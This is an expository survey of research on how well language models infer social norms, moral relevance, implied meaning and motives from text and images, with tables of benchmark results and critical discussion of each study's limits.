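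| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Plans that followed the norm |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 24.5% |
| A hint written by a small vision model | 50.2% |
| A description of the relevant facts, written by people | 67.1% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% |

The description helped almost as much as the rule, although it mentioned no norm and recommended no action. Gemini 3 Pro evidently already had the norms but mostly failed to identify what in the picture made them relevant. The retrieved norms hardly helped, though Zhao and colleagues had not independently checked whether those norms fit the scenes.

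Reporting bias may help explain this failure. A novelist rarely mentions a running tap unless it matters, so a model that learns from text mostly gets details already selected for relevance. It gets plenty of practice at judging those details but very little at spotting them. A camera image includes the tap along with the tiles, the towels and the soap dish, and doesn't mark any of them as important. The people who wrote the descriptions for Gemini 3 Pro had already picked out the relevant details.

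The skill seems trainable. The vision model that wrote the hints is small, and Zhao and colleagues had trained it on images paired with texts that point out the relevant details and the norm. Its hints included the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. The training texts describe what people usually leave out when they write.

Some of the worst results also involved norms that few people would write about. Without help, none of the three models' plans included returning a shared object or washing used dishes. Flatmates write angry notes about dirty dishes, but stories rarely mention a character washing the plate after making a sandwich.

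### Communities that write little

Even a norm that people discuss constantly will be missing from the training text if they discuss it only aloud, in private messages, or in a language that developers don't collect. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) note in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* that more than 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English. In 2020 and 2021, internet access averaged 98% in Northern Europe and about 29% in Africa. People who have access also need literacy, time, money and the inclination to write online.

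In 2021, Johnson and colleagues asked a base version of GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works with clear cultural commitments. GPT-3 presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. It turned a feminist critique by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that assumed men and women are different by nature. It also turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into an argument about controlling immigration. Its summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents mostly kept the values of the originals, which the researchers attribute to wording that many countries had negotiated.

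The prompt contained the policy's text, so GPT-3 didn't need to know anything about Australian norms to summarise it. If the researchers' interpretation is right, the way Americans usually write about guns outweighed the policy's content. But this was an exploratory study of selected texts, and early base models often strayed from the task, so some of the errors may just be bad summaries. GPT-3 may also have summarised the UN documents better because people quote them widely online.

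International surveys provide a more systematic test. In 2023 Aida Ramezani and Yang Xu found that models trained on English predicted moral judgements across many countries less accurately than earlier studies had reported for English speakers. Further training on survey data improved the predictions for other countries but worsened those for English speakers. Three years later, the models in the 90-society comparison still understated the differences between societies.

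Understating differences is partly what a sensible learner does with little evidence. Suppose a learner has read $n$ informative remarks about a norm in one society, and a vast number about the same norm elsewhere. Under standard statistical assumptions, the best estimate for that society is

$$\frac{n}{n+k} \times \text{local average} + \frac{k}{n+k} \times \text{overall average}$$

where $k$ is how much individual remarks vary within a society, divided by how much societies vary from one another (both measured as variances). If $k$ is 10 and the learner has read five remarks, it should move only a third of the way from the overall average to the local one. After a thousand remarks, it should move 99% of the way.

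Language models don't apply this formula, but a model that predicts well from limited data will behave somewhat as if it did. The "overall average" in their training text also differs from the world's average, because it gives the most weight to the people who write the most. A society that leaves few traces in text will therefore look more American than it is. Pooling different speakers, which Labov objected to, makes this worse, because the learner can only count a remark as local if it can tell where the writer comes from.

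If thin evidence is the main cause, models should flatten societies more when they have less text from them, and collecting more text from the societies with the least should help. Post-training could also flatten societies by teaching a model to give answers that raters from a few countries find reasonable, and more local text wouldn't necessarily correct that.

The text about such communities often comes from outsiders. Much of what a model learns about sharing among the Ik probably comes from Turnbull and people who had read him. But outsiders notice what insiders take for granted. A Japanese novelist has little reason to explain that people take off their shoes indoors, while the writer of a guidebook for foreigners will probably explain it in the first chapter. Advice for newcomers may be among the best textual sources on unspoken norms, which fits Goodenough's definition of culture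 as what a newcomer has to learn. But people write such advice mainly about places that attract people with money, so there is far more of it for Tokyo than for the Ik.

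## Do models follow the meaning of a moral case or its wording?

Even when people write plenty about a norm, a model has to apply it to sentences that nobody has written before. Researchers can test this by changing a few words in a familiar case so that its meaning changes. On one such test, several models available in 2025 rated many of the altered cases almost exactly like the originals. Results for newer models are more encouraging, but they mostly measure whether a model ignores changes that don't matter, which is a different ability.

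### From shaming to shaving

GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Sarah Schröder and four colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the original did it "to shave him" in the new version.

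They then had 374 people in the United States rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from -4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini (a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o), Llama-3.1 70b, and CENTAUR, which is the same Llama model further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The instructions told both people and models that strange wording was not a mistake. The table gives average ratings for some of the pairs.

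| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | -2.94 → 0.48 | -3.90 → -3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | ... rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → -1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in | ... an elderly mosquito | -2.36 → 1.22 | -3.47 → -3.28 |
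| Setting traps to kill stray cats | ... rats | -2.78 → 1.24 | -3.96 → -1.59 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner | ... its key | 3.36 → -0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |

People's average rating crossed from one side of neutral to the other in eight of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. The other models' ratings moved more than GPT-4o-mini's, but much less than people's.

| Rater | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
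|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

### Similar text or similar meaning?

Schröder and colleagues had predicted this result from a general point about machine learning. We can expect a trained model to do well on new data that resembles its training data. A language model receives all its input as sequences of tokens, so in their view the resemblance that matters is between sequences. They therefore expect the model to treat two sentences alike if they share nearly all their tokens, even when their meanings differ. They accept that post-training makes answers look more appropriate to human raters, but they don't think it changes how the model generalises, because the model is still learning from text.

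The argument gives a good reason to expect such failures, but it doesn't show that they are unavoidable. Training penalises a model for predicting the same continuation after two similar passages that continue differently. A story about shaving an old man later mentions soap and a towel, while one about shaming him later mentions his sons' revenge. To predict both stories well, a model has to learn that this one word matters a great deal, so it learns from text which sentences to treat as similar. Even a small base model had internal states that separated lying to humiliate a brother from lying to protect him. Llama-3.1 70b also moved almost three times as much as GPT-4o-mini, though both learned from sequences of tokens.

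CENTAUR's extra training on ten million human answers seems to have made little difference, since its answers changed only slightly more than those of the Llama model it came from. Such training apparently doesn't teach a model to notice a decisive word if few of the questions depend on one.

### How much do thirty pairs establish?

The drop in the correlations exaggerates the failure, because the original scenarios were very easy. None had an average human rating between -1.9 and 2.4, so just sorting the acts into good and bad would have given a correlation of 0.99. Nine of the reworded acts had average ratings within half a point of neutral, so they require finer distinctions.

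High correlations can hide other errors too. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues that compared two OpenAI models' predictions with ratings from 940 people. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did.

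Many of the reworded scenarios were also bizarre, so it is hard to say how a sensible person should rate them. In one, a man offers to help a neighbour paint his dog, and in another, a man prevents his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. People disagreed more about these versions, with a typical standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 1.6 for the originals. But about 190 people rated each version, so the averages are accurate to within a few tenths of a point, and the disagreement can't explain why GPT-4o-mini's ratings were so far from them.

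People may also have relied on familiar wording at times. They rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection 1.76 on average, well above neutral, and some of them probably read *into* as *across*.

Only four of the rewordings clearly reversed people's verdict, moving the average more than a point past neutral. These were the cases of the prisoners, the mosquito, the rats, and a runner who "ran on the course" to win a marathon instead of taking a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini failed on all four by staying on the original side of neutral, but four items are limited evidence for a claim about language models in general.

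The statistics are also less clear for the two larger models, Llama and CENTAUR. Their ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at 0.80 and 0.83, respectively, compared with 0.54 for people. Neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but a separate analysis did find that the rewording affected these models differently from people.

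None of the four models was among the strongest available in 2025, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody appears to have published a retest of the 30 pairs on reasoning models or on models from 2026. We therefore can't tell from these results whether current systems make the same mistakes, and the closest evidence comes from related experiments.

### The facsimile problem

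A model can also get a case right for the wrong reason. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) calls this the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original scenarios look like an example. They matched people's ratings almost perfectly, and only the reworded versions showed that the model's ratings depended little on what made the acts right or wrong.

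Wallace and Atkins had drawn a similar distinction about kinship terms, between an analysis that predicts how people use the words and one that also represents how they choose them. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the *Nature* paper, separates moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. May doesn't think current systems are competent, but thinks future ones might be.

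Some of the tests that Haas and colleagues propose would use cases that can't have been in a model's training data, designed so that its usual answers would be wrong. Others would repeat one case in different words and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Oh and Demberg also found, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, that answers were highly sensitive to the form of the prompt and biased by how the options were presented.

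The proposal most relevant to shaming and shaving is to add and remove details of a case, some of which matter morally and some of which don't. For example, lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie keeps her surprise party secret, so a competent model should change its answer when that detail is added. It should give the same answer whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday, because the day makes no moral difference.

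A test needs to include both morally relevant and irrelevant changes to a case. A model that always repeats its first answer would pass a test that changed only irrelevant details, such as the day of the week. GPT-4o-mini might have looked consistent on such a test, but it barely reacted when *wrongfully* was changed to *rightfully*.

Correct answers to many new pairs of both kinds would be close to the best possible evidence that a model follows the meaning of a case. They wouldn't prove that it understands morality as people do, since a good enough imitation would also pass both halves.

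### Picking out what matters

Before judging a case, a person has to notice which of its features matter. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call this moral sensitivity in *Beyond Verdicts*. They surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' ethical abilities published between 2020 and 2025, and found that researchers rarely tested it directly. All but one of the evaluations asked for verdicts, and only a third examined whether models could weigh the relevant features. Almost all used scenarios whose writers had already selected those features, and just one gave models a raw stream of information.

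Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to measure how much this selection helps. They first gave six models 12 scenarios from published research and asked which features mattered, how much, and why. Members of the public answered the same questions, and 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing that some came from models. In a second experiment, they used 12 unpublished scenarios, with morally loaded language removed and the important facts mixed in with irrelevant ones.

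They summarised the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each source of answers a score $\beta$. The probability that judges prefer an answer from source $i$ to one from source $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The public's score is set at zero. On the published scenarios, four models beat the public at identifying relevant features, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33. On the new scenarios, no model beat the public and three did worse, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowest, at -0.35.

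The reversal that Kilov and colleagues call striking looks smaller when the scores are converted to win rates. GPT-4o's score of 0.33 means that judges preferred its answer about 58% of the time. Claude's score fell from 0.14 to -0.35, which means its win rate against the public fell from about 53% to about 41%. The researchers had also hand-picked the best of several public answers for each scenario. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on the new scenarios, so judges may have been responding partly to style. Each experiment had only twelve cases, too few to rule out that one set suited the models better.

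Irrelevant material can also affect verdicts. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short unrelated stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. Unpleasant stories made the small model Llama 3.2 3B over 30% less likely, on average, to choose the better action in cases with an obvious answer. Pleasant and neutral stories also made its choices worse, which suggests confusion more than anything like a bad mood. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, showed no significant change on two of the three sets of questions.

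### Do newer models see through the noise?

Several researchers who ran the 12-case experiments have since become much more optimistic. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-5.4. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a scenario, first from the scenario alone and then with irrelevant details, an unrelated story, or somebody else's earlier conversation with a chatbot added as a distraction.

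The researchers used another model to turn each feature into a vector, matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list, and averaged the similarities. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, where identical lists would score 1. Lists for two unrelated scenarios scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A far smaller model, with half a billion parameters, sometimes scored no higher than lists for unrelated scenarios.

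This is good evidence that strong models can keep track of a case's subject matter despite a lot of clutter, but weaker evidence that they keep track of the details that decide the case. The similarity measure is itself distributional, and Kilov and colleagues trace it to Harris and Firth. Such measures tend to put opposites close together, so "she had agreed to it" and "she had not agreed to it" could well count as nearly the same feature. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse, and that a model could score well by giving generic lists. All the changes were also supposed to be irrelevant, so the experiment doesn't test whether models respond to changes that matter.

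Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, looked at what models leave out. In an earlier project, MoReBench, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and the best models' essays covered only about 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because writing an essay means selecting and organising points instead of listing them all, so they asked models to write lists too.

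| Model | Share of philosophers' points covered, essay | Share covered, list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. They are probably right, but the small models' scores suggest that listing considerations is easy, since points about honesty, consent and the effects on other people fit many dilemmas. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' points, yet its choices became much worse after an unrelated story, so naming a consideration evidently doesn't ensure that it will determine the verdict.

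Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on most of these experiments, now thinks that moral sensitivity in written scenarios "basically seems solved" (Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*), though he allows that the test may not be hard enough. A person who condenses a real situation into a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters morally. Gemini 3 Pro's trouble with pictures of everyday scenes, where nobody had picked out these details for it, fits his caution.

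### Was this the structuralists' trouble with opposites?

Distributional methods had trouble with opposites, which was one reason to predict that models would miss small changes that reverse a verdict. Three of the 30 rewordings swap opposites: *wrongfully* and *rightfully*, too *much* and too *little* change from a shopkeeper, and giving someone a coat when it is *cold* and when it is *warm*. People lowered their ratings by 1.5 to 4 points. GPT-4o-mini lowered its rating by less than 0.1 in the first two cases and not at all in the third, which fits the prediction.

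However, the most memorable failures don't involve opposites. *Shame* and *shave* differ by one letter, but people use them in quite different contexts, so Harris's method would have easily separated them. It would also have separated *neighbour* from *mosquito*. In these cases GPT-4o-mini seems to have given one decisive word too little weight against a dozen familiar ones. This looks more like the problem early distributional models had with composition. If a model represents a sentence by adding up its word vectors, changing one word in thirteen barely alters the total.

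So structuralists predicted where models would be weak better than they predicted why. Their record gives little reason to think the weakness is permanent. Large text collections contain many passages that distinguish rightful convictions from wrongful ones, and Schröder and colleagues note that larger models fail less often with negation and opposites. The strongest models of late 2026 probably no longer condemn a man for giving an elder a shave.

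Models may still respond inconsistently to subtler changes. Lazar describes an experiment with 100 "ladders", each a set of seven statements that differ only in the amount of some good or bad thing. To invent an example, a ladder might run from a clinic that treats ten patients to one that treats ten thousand. The researchers had models choose repeatedly between each statement and 30 unrelated ones. A model with coherent preferences should choose the clinic more often as the number of patients rises. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for keeping the statements in the right order. A base model scored 10%, though base models often fail to recognise such tasks.

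Some of the violations may be due to chance. The researchers repeated each comparison only 20 times, and if a model's true preference rises from 50% to 55% between two steps, samples of that size will show it falling about a third of the time. But when asked about the ladders directly, the models put the statements in the expected order about 97% of the time. They could identify which clinic did more good, yet that difference didn't always affect their choices between the clinic and something else.

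## Can text teach what people intend and why they act?

Suppose a waiter tips a glass of water over a customer. If he tripped, it was an accident, and most people would forgive him. If he did it because she had complained about the soup, it was an insult. If he did it because her sleeve had caught fire, he was helping her. The customer gets equally wet each time, but people seriously blame the waiter only for the insult. A learner that knows the rule against soaking customers but can't work out why the waiter did it doesn't know when to apply the rule.

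Writers often leave such reasons out. A bare report of the waiter's movements omits the intention behind them, as Geertz's film of a wink does, and Cheng and Cotterell's bound limits what anyone can tell from an isolated remark. But a language model is trained on whole documents, and there is a good argument that learning to predict them pushes it towards inferring what their writers intend.

### From predicting words to inferring authors

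Andreas (2022) notes in *Language Models as Agent Models* that what people write next depends on what they believe and want. A model that infers an author's beliefs and aims from the first half of a document will therefore predict the second half better, even though nobody tells it what the author was thinking.

The simplest case is an imaginary encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of claims A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article is an unsigned list of ten claims that its one author believes. Suppose that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. If an article starts with $n$ claims from A, the author can't be a believer in B alone, and the probability that the author believes only A is

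$$\frac{2^n}{2^n + 1}$$

because an author who believes everything would pick from A only half the time. The probability is 2/3 after one claim and 32/33 after five. The next claim will then come from A with probability 5/6 after one claim and 65/66 after five. A model that ignored the author would put it at 1/2 every time, and training would penalise the model for that.

Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles. A linear probe of its internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. This is about the best possible accuracy from five claims, since an author who believes everything will occasionally pick five in a row from the same set. Setting the network's starting state to the average for articles by believers in A made it write like one of them 89% of the time.

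For real authors, Andreas describes a chain of steps. Beliefs and desires lead a person to form an intention, such as getting a neighbour to stop smoking on the balcony, and the intention leads to a text. The model sees only the text. Its best prediction of the next word is an average over the intentions the author might have:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_I p(\text{next} \mid I, \text{text so far}) \; p(I \mid \text{text so far})$$

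The last factor is a guess about the author's intention $I$. A model that predicts well has to behave roughly as if it calculated this sum, even if it doesn't do so explicitly.

A 2017 experiment shows this happening with real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single number inside the network came to track whether the reviewer wanted to praise or criticise, and it predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were positive. When the researchers fixed this number at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. The network had received no feedback on its writing, so the result is evidence of what text alone can teach. But wanting to praise or criticise a product is about the simplest intention a writer can have, and words like *great* and *awful* make it obvious.

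The argument depends on several conditions. An author's beliefs and aims must hold together for at least the length of a document, as they do in most product reviews, even though different reviews contradict one another. The intention must also affect the wording, because distinguishing two motives that produce the same text doesn't help a model predict that text. Some text, such as automatically generated pages, has no such intention behind it. Finally, the model has to find the link between intention and wording. Andreas warns that learning hidden causes without labels often goes wrong, and suggests that even a few documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help.

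Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial representations of other people's intentions, and denies that a model trained this way has a single set of beliefs of its own. The network trained on the encyclopedia could imitate any of the three types of author without holding any type's beliefs as its own.

### Early tests of implied meaning

Someone who answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" means no. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) took 600 exchanges like this from a public collection and tested whether models gave the right ending ("which means no") a higher probability than the wrong one ("which means yes"). People chose correctly 86% of the time on average. In each family of base models, the best-performing size scored between 51% and 61%, while guessing would score 50%. GPT-3 scored 58%, or 69% when given five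 solved examples.

Only one kind of post-training made a big difference. OpenAI's models, trained on instructions written separately for each example, scored above 70%, and GPT-4 reached 82%. Models whose developers had written one instruction for a whole set of examples did no better than base models. Ruis and colleagues concluded that training on text alone hadn't produced this ability, though it might in much larger models.

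*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compared models with 374 people on seven language skills. In one story, Henry switches off the television and picks up a textbook just before his mother comes in. She asks what he has been doing, and he says "Reading". The models had to choose the reason for his answer from four options. The best models came close to people on some skills, but they were weakest on jokes, irony, and remarks that deliberately break a rule of conversation, such as a woman's praise for the latte when she is asked about the person she was with last night.

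Text seldom explains why somebody told a white lie or dropped a hint, but Hu and colleagues point out that it may describe what happened next. If characters who hear "It's cold in here" often go and close a window, a model can learn what the remark was for without reading an explanation.

The models may also have used cruder clues. They still did reasonably well on most tasks after the researchers shuffled the words of each story, so vocabulary alone must have helped a lot. A reader who sees *fighting* among the jumbled words can guess that "it is so pleasant here" is ironic. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the models relied on such clues or had formed rough representations of what the characters were thinking, as Andreas's argument would suggest.

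### What newer base models pick up

The conclusion that text alone is not enough has become less convincing. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test about gloves and fingerprints on newer base models.

| Base model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, earlier result) | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 69.5% |
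| OLMo-2 (7 billion) | 71.7% |
| OLMo-2 (32 billion) | 75.5% |

Without any post-training, the best of these models scored about 70% of the way from guessing to the human average. A Qwen model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters outperformed it, and Yu and colleagues attribute this to more and better training text. But the newer models may have been trained on some of the test items, which had been public for years, and on conversations written by post-trained chatbots.

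Yu and colleagues also asked models to explain why a speaker chose one reply over another. Asked "Are you going to the gym?", a colleague might admit to having been lazy lately or answer "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke between friends. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged around 6, and their fully post-trained versions averaged about 8 or more. In direct comparisons, the post-trained version won 80% to 90% of the time.

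Post-training probably improves a model's explanations more than its understanding. GPT-4o drafted the reference answers and GPT-4.1 did the marking, so models that write like an assistant had an advantage. Human markers mostly agreed with GPT-4.1, but they may have liked the same style. In multiple-choice tests, where style matters less, *PUB* (2024) found that the advantage of instruction-trained models over base models shrank as the models got larger.

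### Recent tests of post-trained models

In November 2026, the best model did better than native speakers at understanding implied meaning in sitcoms. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) used English dialogue from *The Big Bang Theory* and Mandarin dialogue from *My Own Swordsman* to test eight post-trained models and ten native speakers of each language on the same 60 questions. The table gives some of the English results.

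| | Jokes | Irony | Rules of conversation broken on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66% | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 85% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27% | 48% | 47% |

Gemini also beat native speakers on two of the three skills in Mandarin and came within a point of them on the other. Some of this performance may come from memorisation, because the right answer to each question about a joke was the original punchline, and scripts of famous sitcoms are easy to find online. Cao and colleagues did change the characters' names and condense the scenes. But they also turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

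Every model did worse on the sitcoms than on short stories written for such tests. Even Gemini dropped from 100% on English jokes in the stories to 78% on the sitcoms. The author of a test story puts in whatever the reader needs, whereas a scriptwriter can leave a lot to the actors' faces. This fits the prediction that models would miss intent when the writer leaves out the situation. But the sitcom questions may just be harder, and the experiment can't rule that out because people didn't answer the questions about the stories.

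Models' errors tended to be literal readings more often than people's did. On Mandarin irony, literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors, compared with 15% of people's. Telling the models to consider the speaker's state of mind shifted the mix of their errors from literal readings toward other misreadings. Evidently, a model can detect that a remark isn't meant literally and still misinterpret it.

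Literal reading is a particular problem with permissions, because a model learns what is allowed but misses the ban that comes with it. Literally, "You can smoke if you open a window" leaves open what happens when the window is shut, but most people would take it to forbid smoking then. In "There's a balcony if you want to smoke", the balcony exists whether or not you do. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages on both kinds of sentence. People read "if" as "only if" more than 88% of the time in the first kind, and recognised the second kind 57% of the time. Many of the models used the literal meaning, and some read "only if" into every sentence.

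Models can also read too much into a remark. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, kept a question the same and changed who asks it and when. In one case, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren repeatedly found that people gave speakers the benefit of the doubt, while models gave too much weight to a single negative detail.

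On 400 difficult items, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, and people averaged 88%. This comparison favors people. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, and then scored people against that agreement, so the human average could hardly have been below 80%. They also picked many of the 400 because people disagreed with the answer GPT-4o had assigned when it wrote the item. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%. Better instructions on how to interpret a speaker raised the small model GPT-5-nano from 41% to 73% on the full set, so it must have learned a good deal that its lower score didn't reflect.

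### Why did the doctor report the fraud?

Besides understanding what others say, people judge their motives for acting. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested such judgments with a hospital story. Dr Schmitt has billed a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, to the authorities, or to a national newspaper.

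Other researchers had already given the story to two samples of 125 and 742 people. Each person read one version and rated Dr Bauer from 1 to 6 on sixteen traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and on twelve possible motives. The motives covered duty ("wanted to do the right thing"), helping others, self-interest, and hostility ("wanted to humiliate others"). Wu and Dreher had five post-trained models play members of the German public of various ages and answer the same questions 200 times for each version and sample.

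The models largely reproduced people's ranking of Dr Bauer's character across the four versions. Their average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 for the smaller sample and 0.75 to 0.94 for the larger. With only four averages to compare, a high correlation is easy to get. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 on the smaller sample even though it gave the same rating to a doctor who kept quiet and one who went to the newspaper, whereas people clearly preferred the second.

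The motives matched much less well. The table, which uses the smaller human sample, shows how much the average rating changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
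| Helping others | -0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | -0.80 | -1.06 | -0.73 | -2.76 | -0.31 | -3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | -0.20 | -0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | -0.38 |

Every model treated reporting the fraud as a sign that Dr Bauer wanted to help others, but people on average did not. This may be partly because the question doesn't say which others. Keeping quiet helps Dr Schmitt, while reporting the fraud may help patients. People could have had either in mind, but the models seem to have interpreted "others" mainly as patients or the public.

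That can't explain the difference in hostility. Most of the rise in people's ratings comes from the version in which the doctor told the newspaper. People rated hostility at 2.06 for the doctor who stayed silent, 1.98 for the one who told the compliance department, 2.50 for the one who went to the authorities and 3.68 for the one who told the newspaper. The models' ratings for the newspaper version ranged from 1.32 to 2.63. People evidently suspected that somebody who takes a colleague's fraud to the press may want to hurt the colleague, and the models' ratings mostly didn't reflect that suspicion.

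Hostility also counted for less in the models' judgements than in people's. Among people, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, holding the other motives and the version of the story fixed. In most models, the change in rating ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 points higher. The difference from people was statistically significant in four of the five models and narrowly missed significance in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

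A third comparison is harder to interpret because the two human samples differed in age and recruitment as well as in the wording they read. The larger sample read that they only heard about the fraud some time later, and they gave Dr Bauer 0.34 points less credit for a sense of duty than the smaller sample did. No model's rating changed by more than 0.07 points when it got the same wording and a matching set of ages. Because of the other differences between the human samples, Wu and Dreher don't attribute the gap between them to the wording.

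They add several other caveats. They used one story and five models, and did not register their analyses in advance. People and models rated motives and character in the same questionnaire, so the results don't show that anyone judged motive before character. The models' ratings were also bunched near the top of the scale, which can make relationships between ratings look weaker than they are. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave the maximum on all three questions about duty.

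Wu and Dreher can't say whether training text, post-training or something about the prompts caused the differences. Text is a plausible cause, because people who think a colleague reported a fraud out of spite are more likely to say so in conversation than in print. But developers also train assistants to be generous about people, which could have the same effect. Asking base models the same questions would help separate the effects of text and post-training.

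Arai and Ren's models overestimated ill will, while these models underestimated it. The tasks are very different, but both errors may come from giving too much weight to one conspicuous detail, a confident tone in one task and the exposure of a fraud in the other.

### Why conduct doesn't settle what people want

Even a model that could predict everything a person would ever do might not know what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two functions. The reward function $R$ gives a score to each thing the person could do in each situation, according to how much they want it. The planner $p$ turns those wants into conduct $\pi$, and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the conduct, and has to solve

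$$p(R) = \pi$$

for both unknowns at once. Suppose that a guest at a party can smoke on the balcony or in the living room, and always picks the balcony.

| What the guest wants | Balcony | Living room | How the guest chooses | What the guest does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To spare the others | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher score | Balcony |
| To annoy the others | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower score | Balcony |
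| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | Goes to the balcony out of habit | Balcony |

All three accounts fit the guest's behavior perfectly, and watching the guest at a hundred more parties wouldn't show which is right. The difference matters to anyone who wants to do what the guest would like. A host who believed the first account would leave the balcony door open, while one who believed the second would lock it.

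Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second account, absurd as it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Turning the first account into the second takes little more than two minus signs, one on the wants and one on the way of choosing, so the two are about equally simple. The third may be simpler still, since it only has to state what the guest does. A sensible account of a real person would also have to specify how forgetful, impatient or overconfident that person is in each kind of situation, so it is probably longer than accounts like the second and third.

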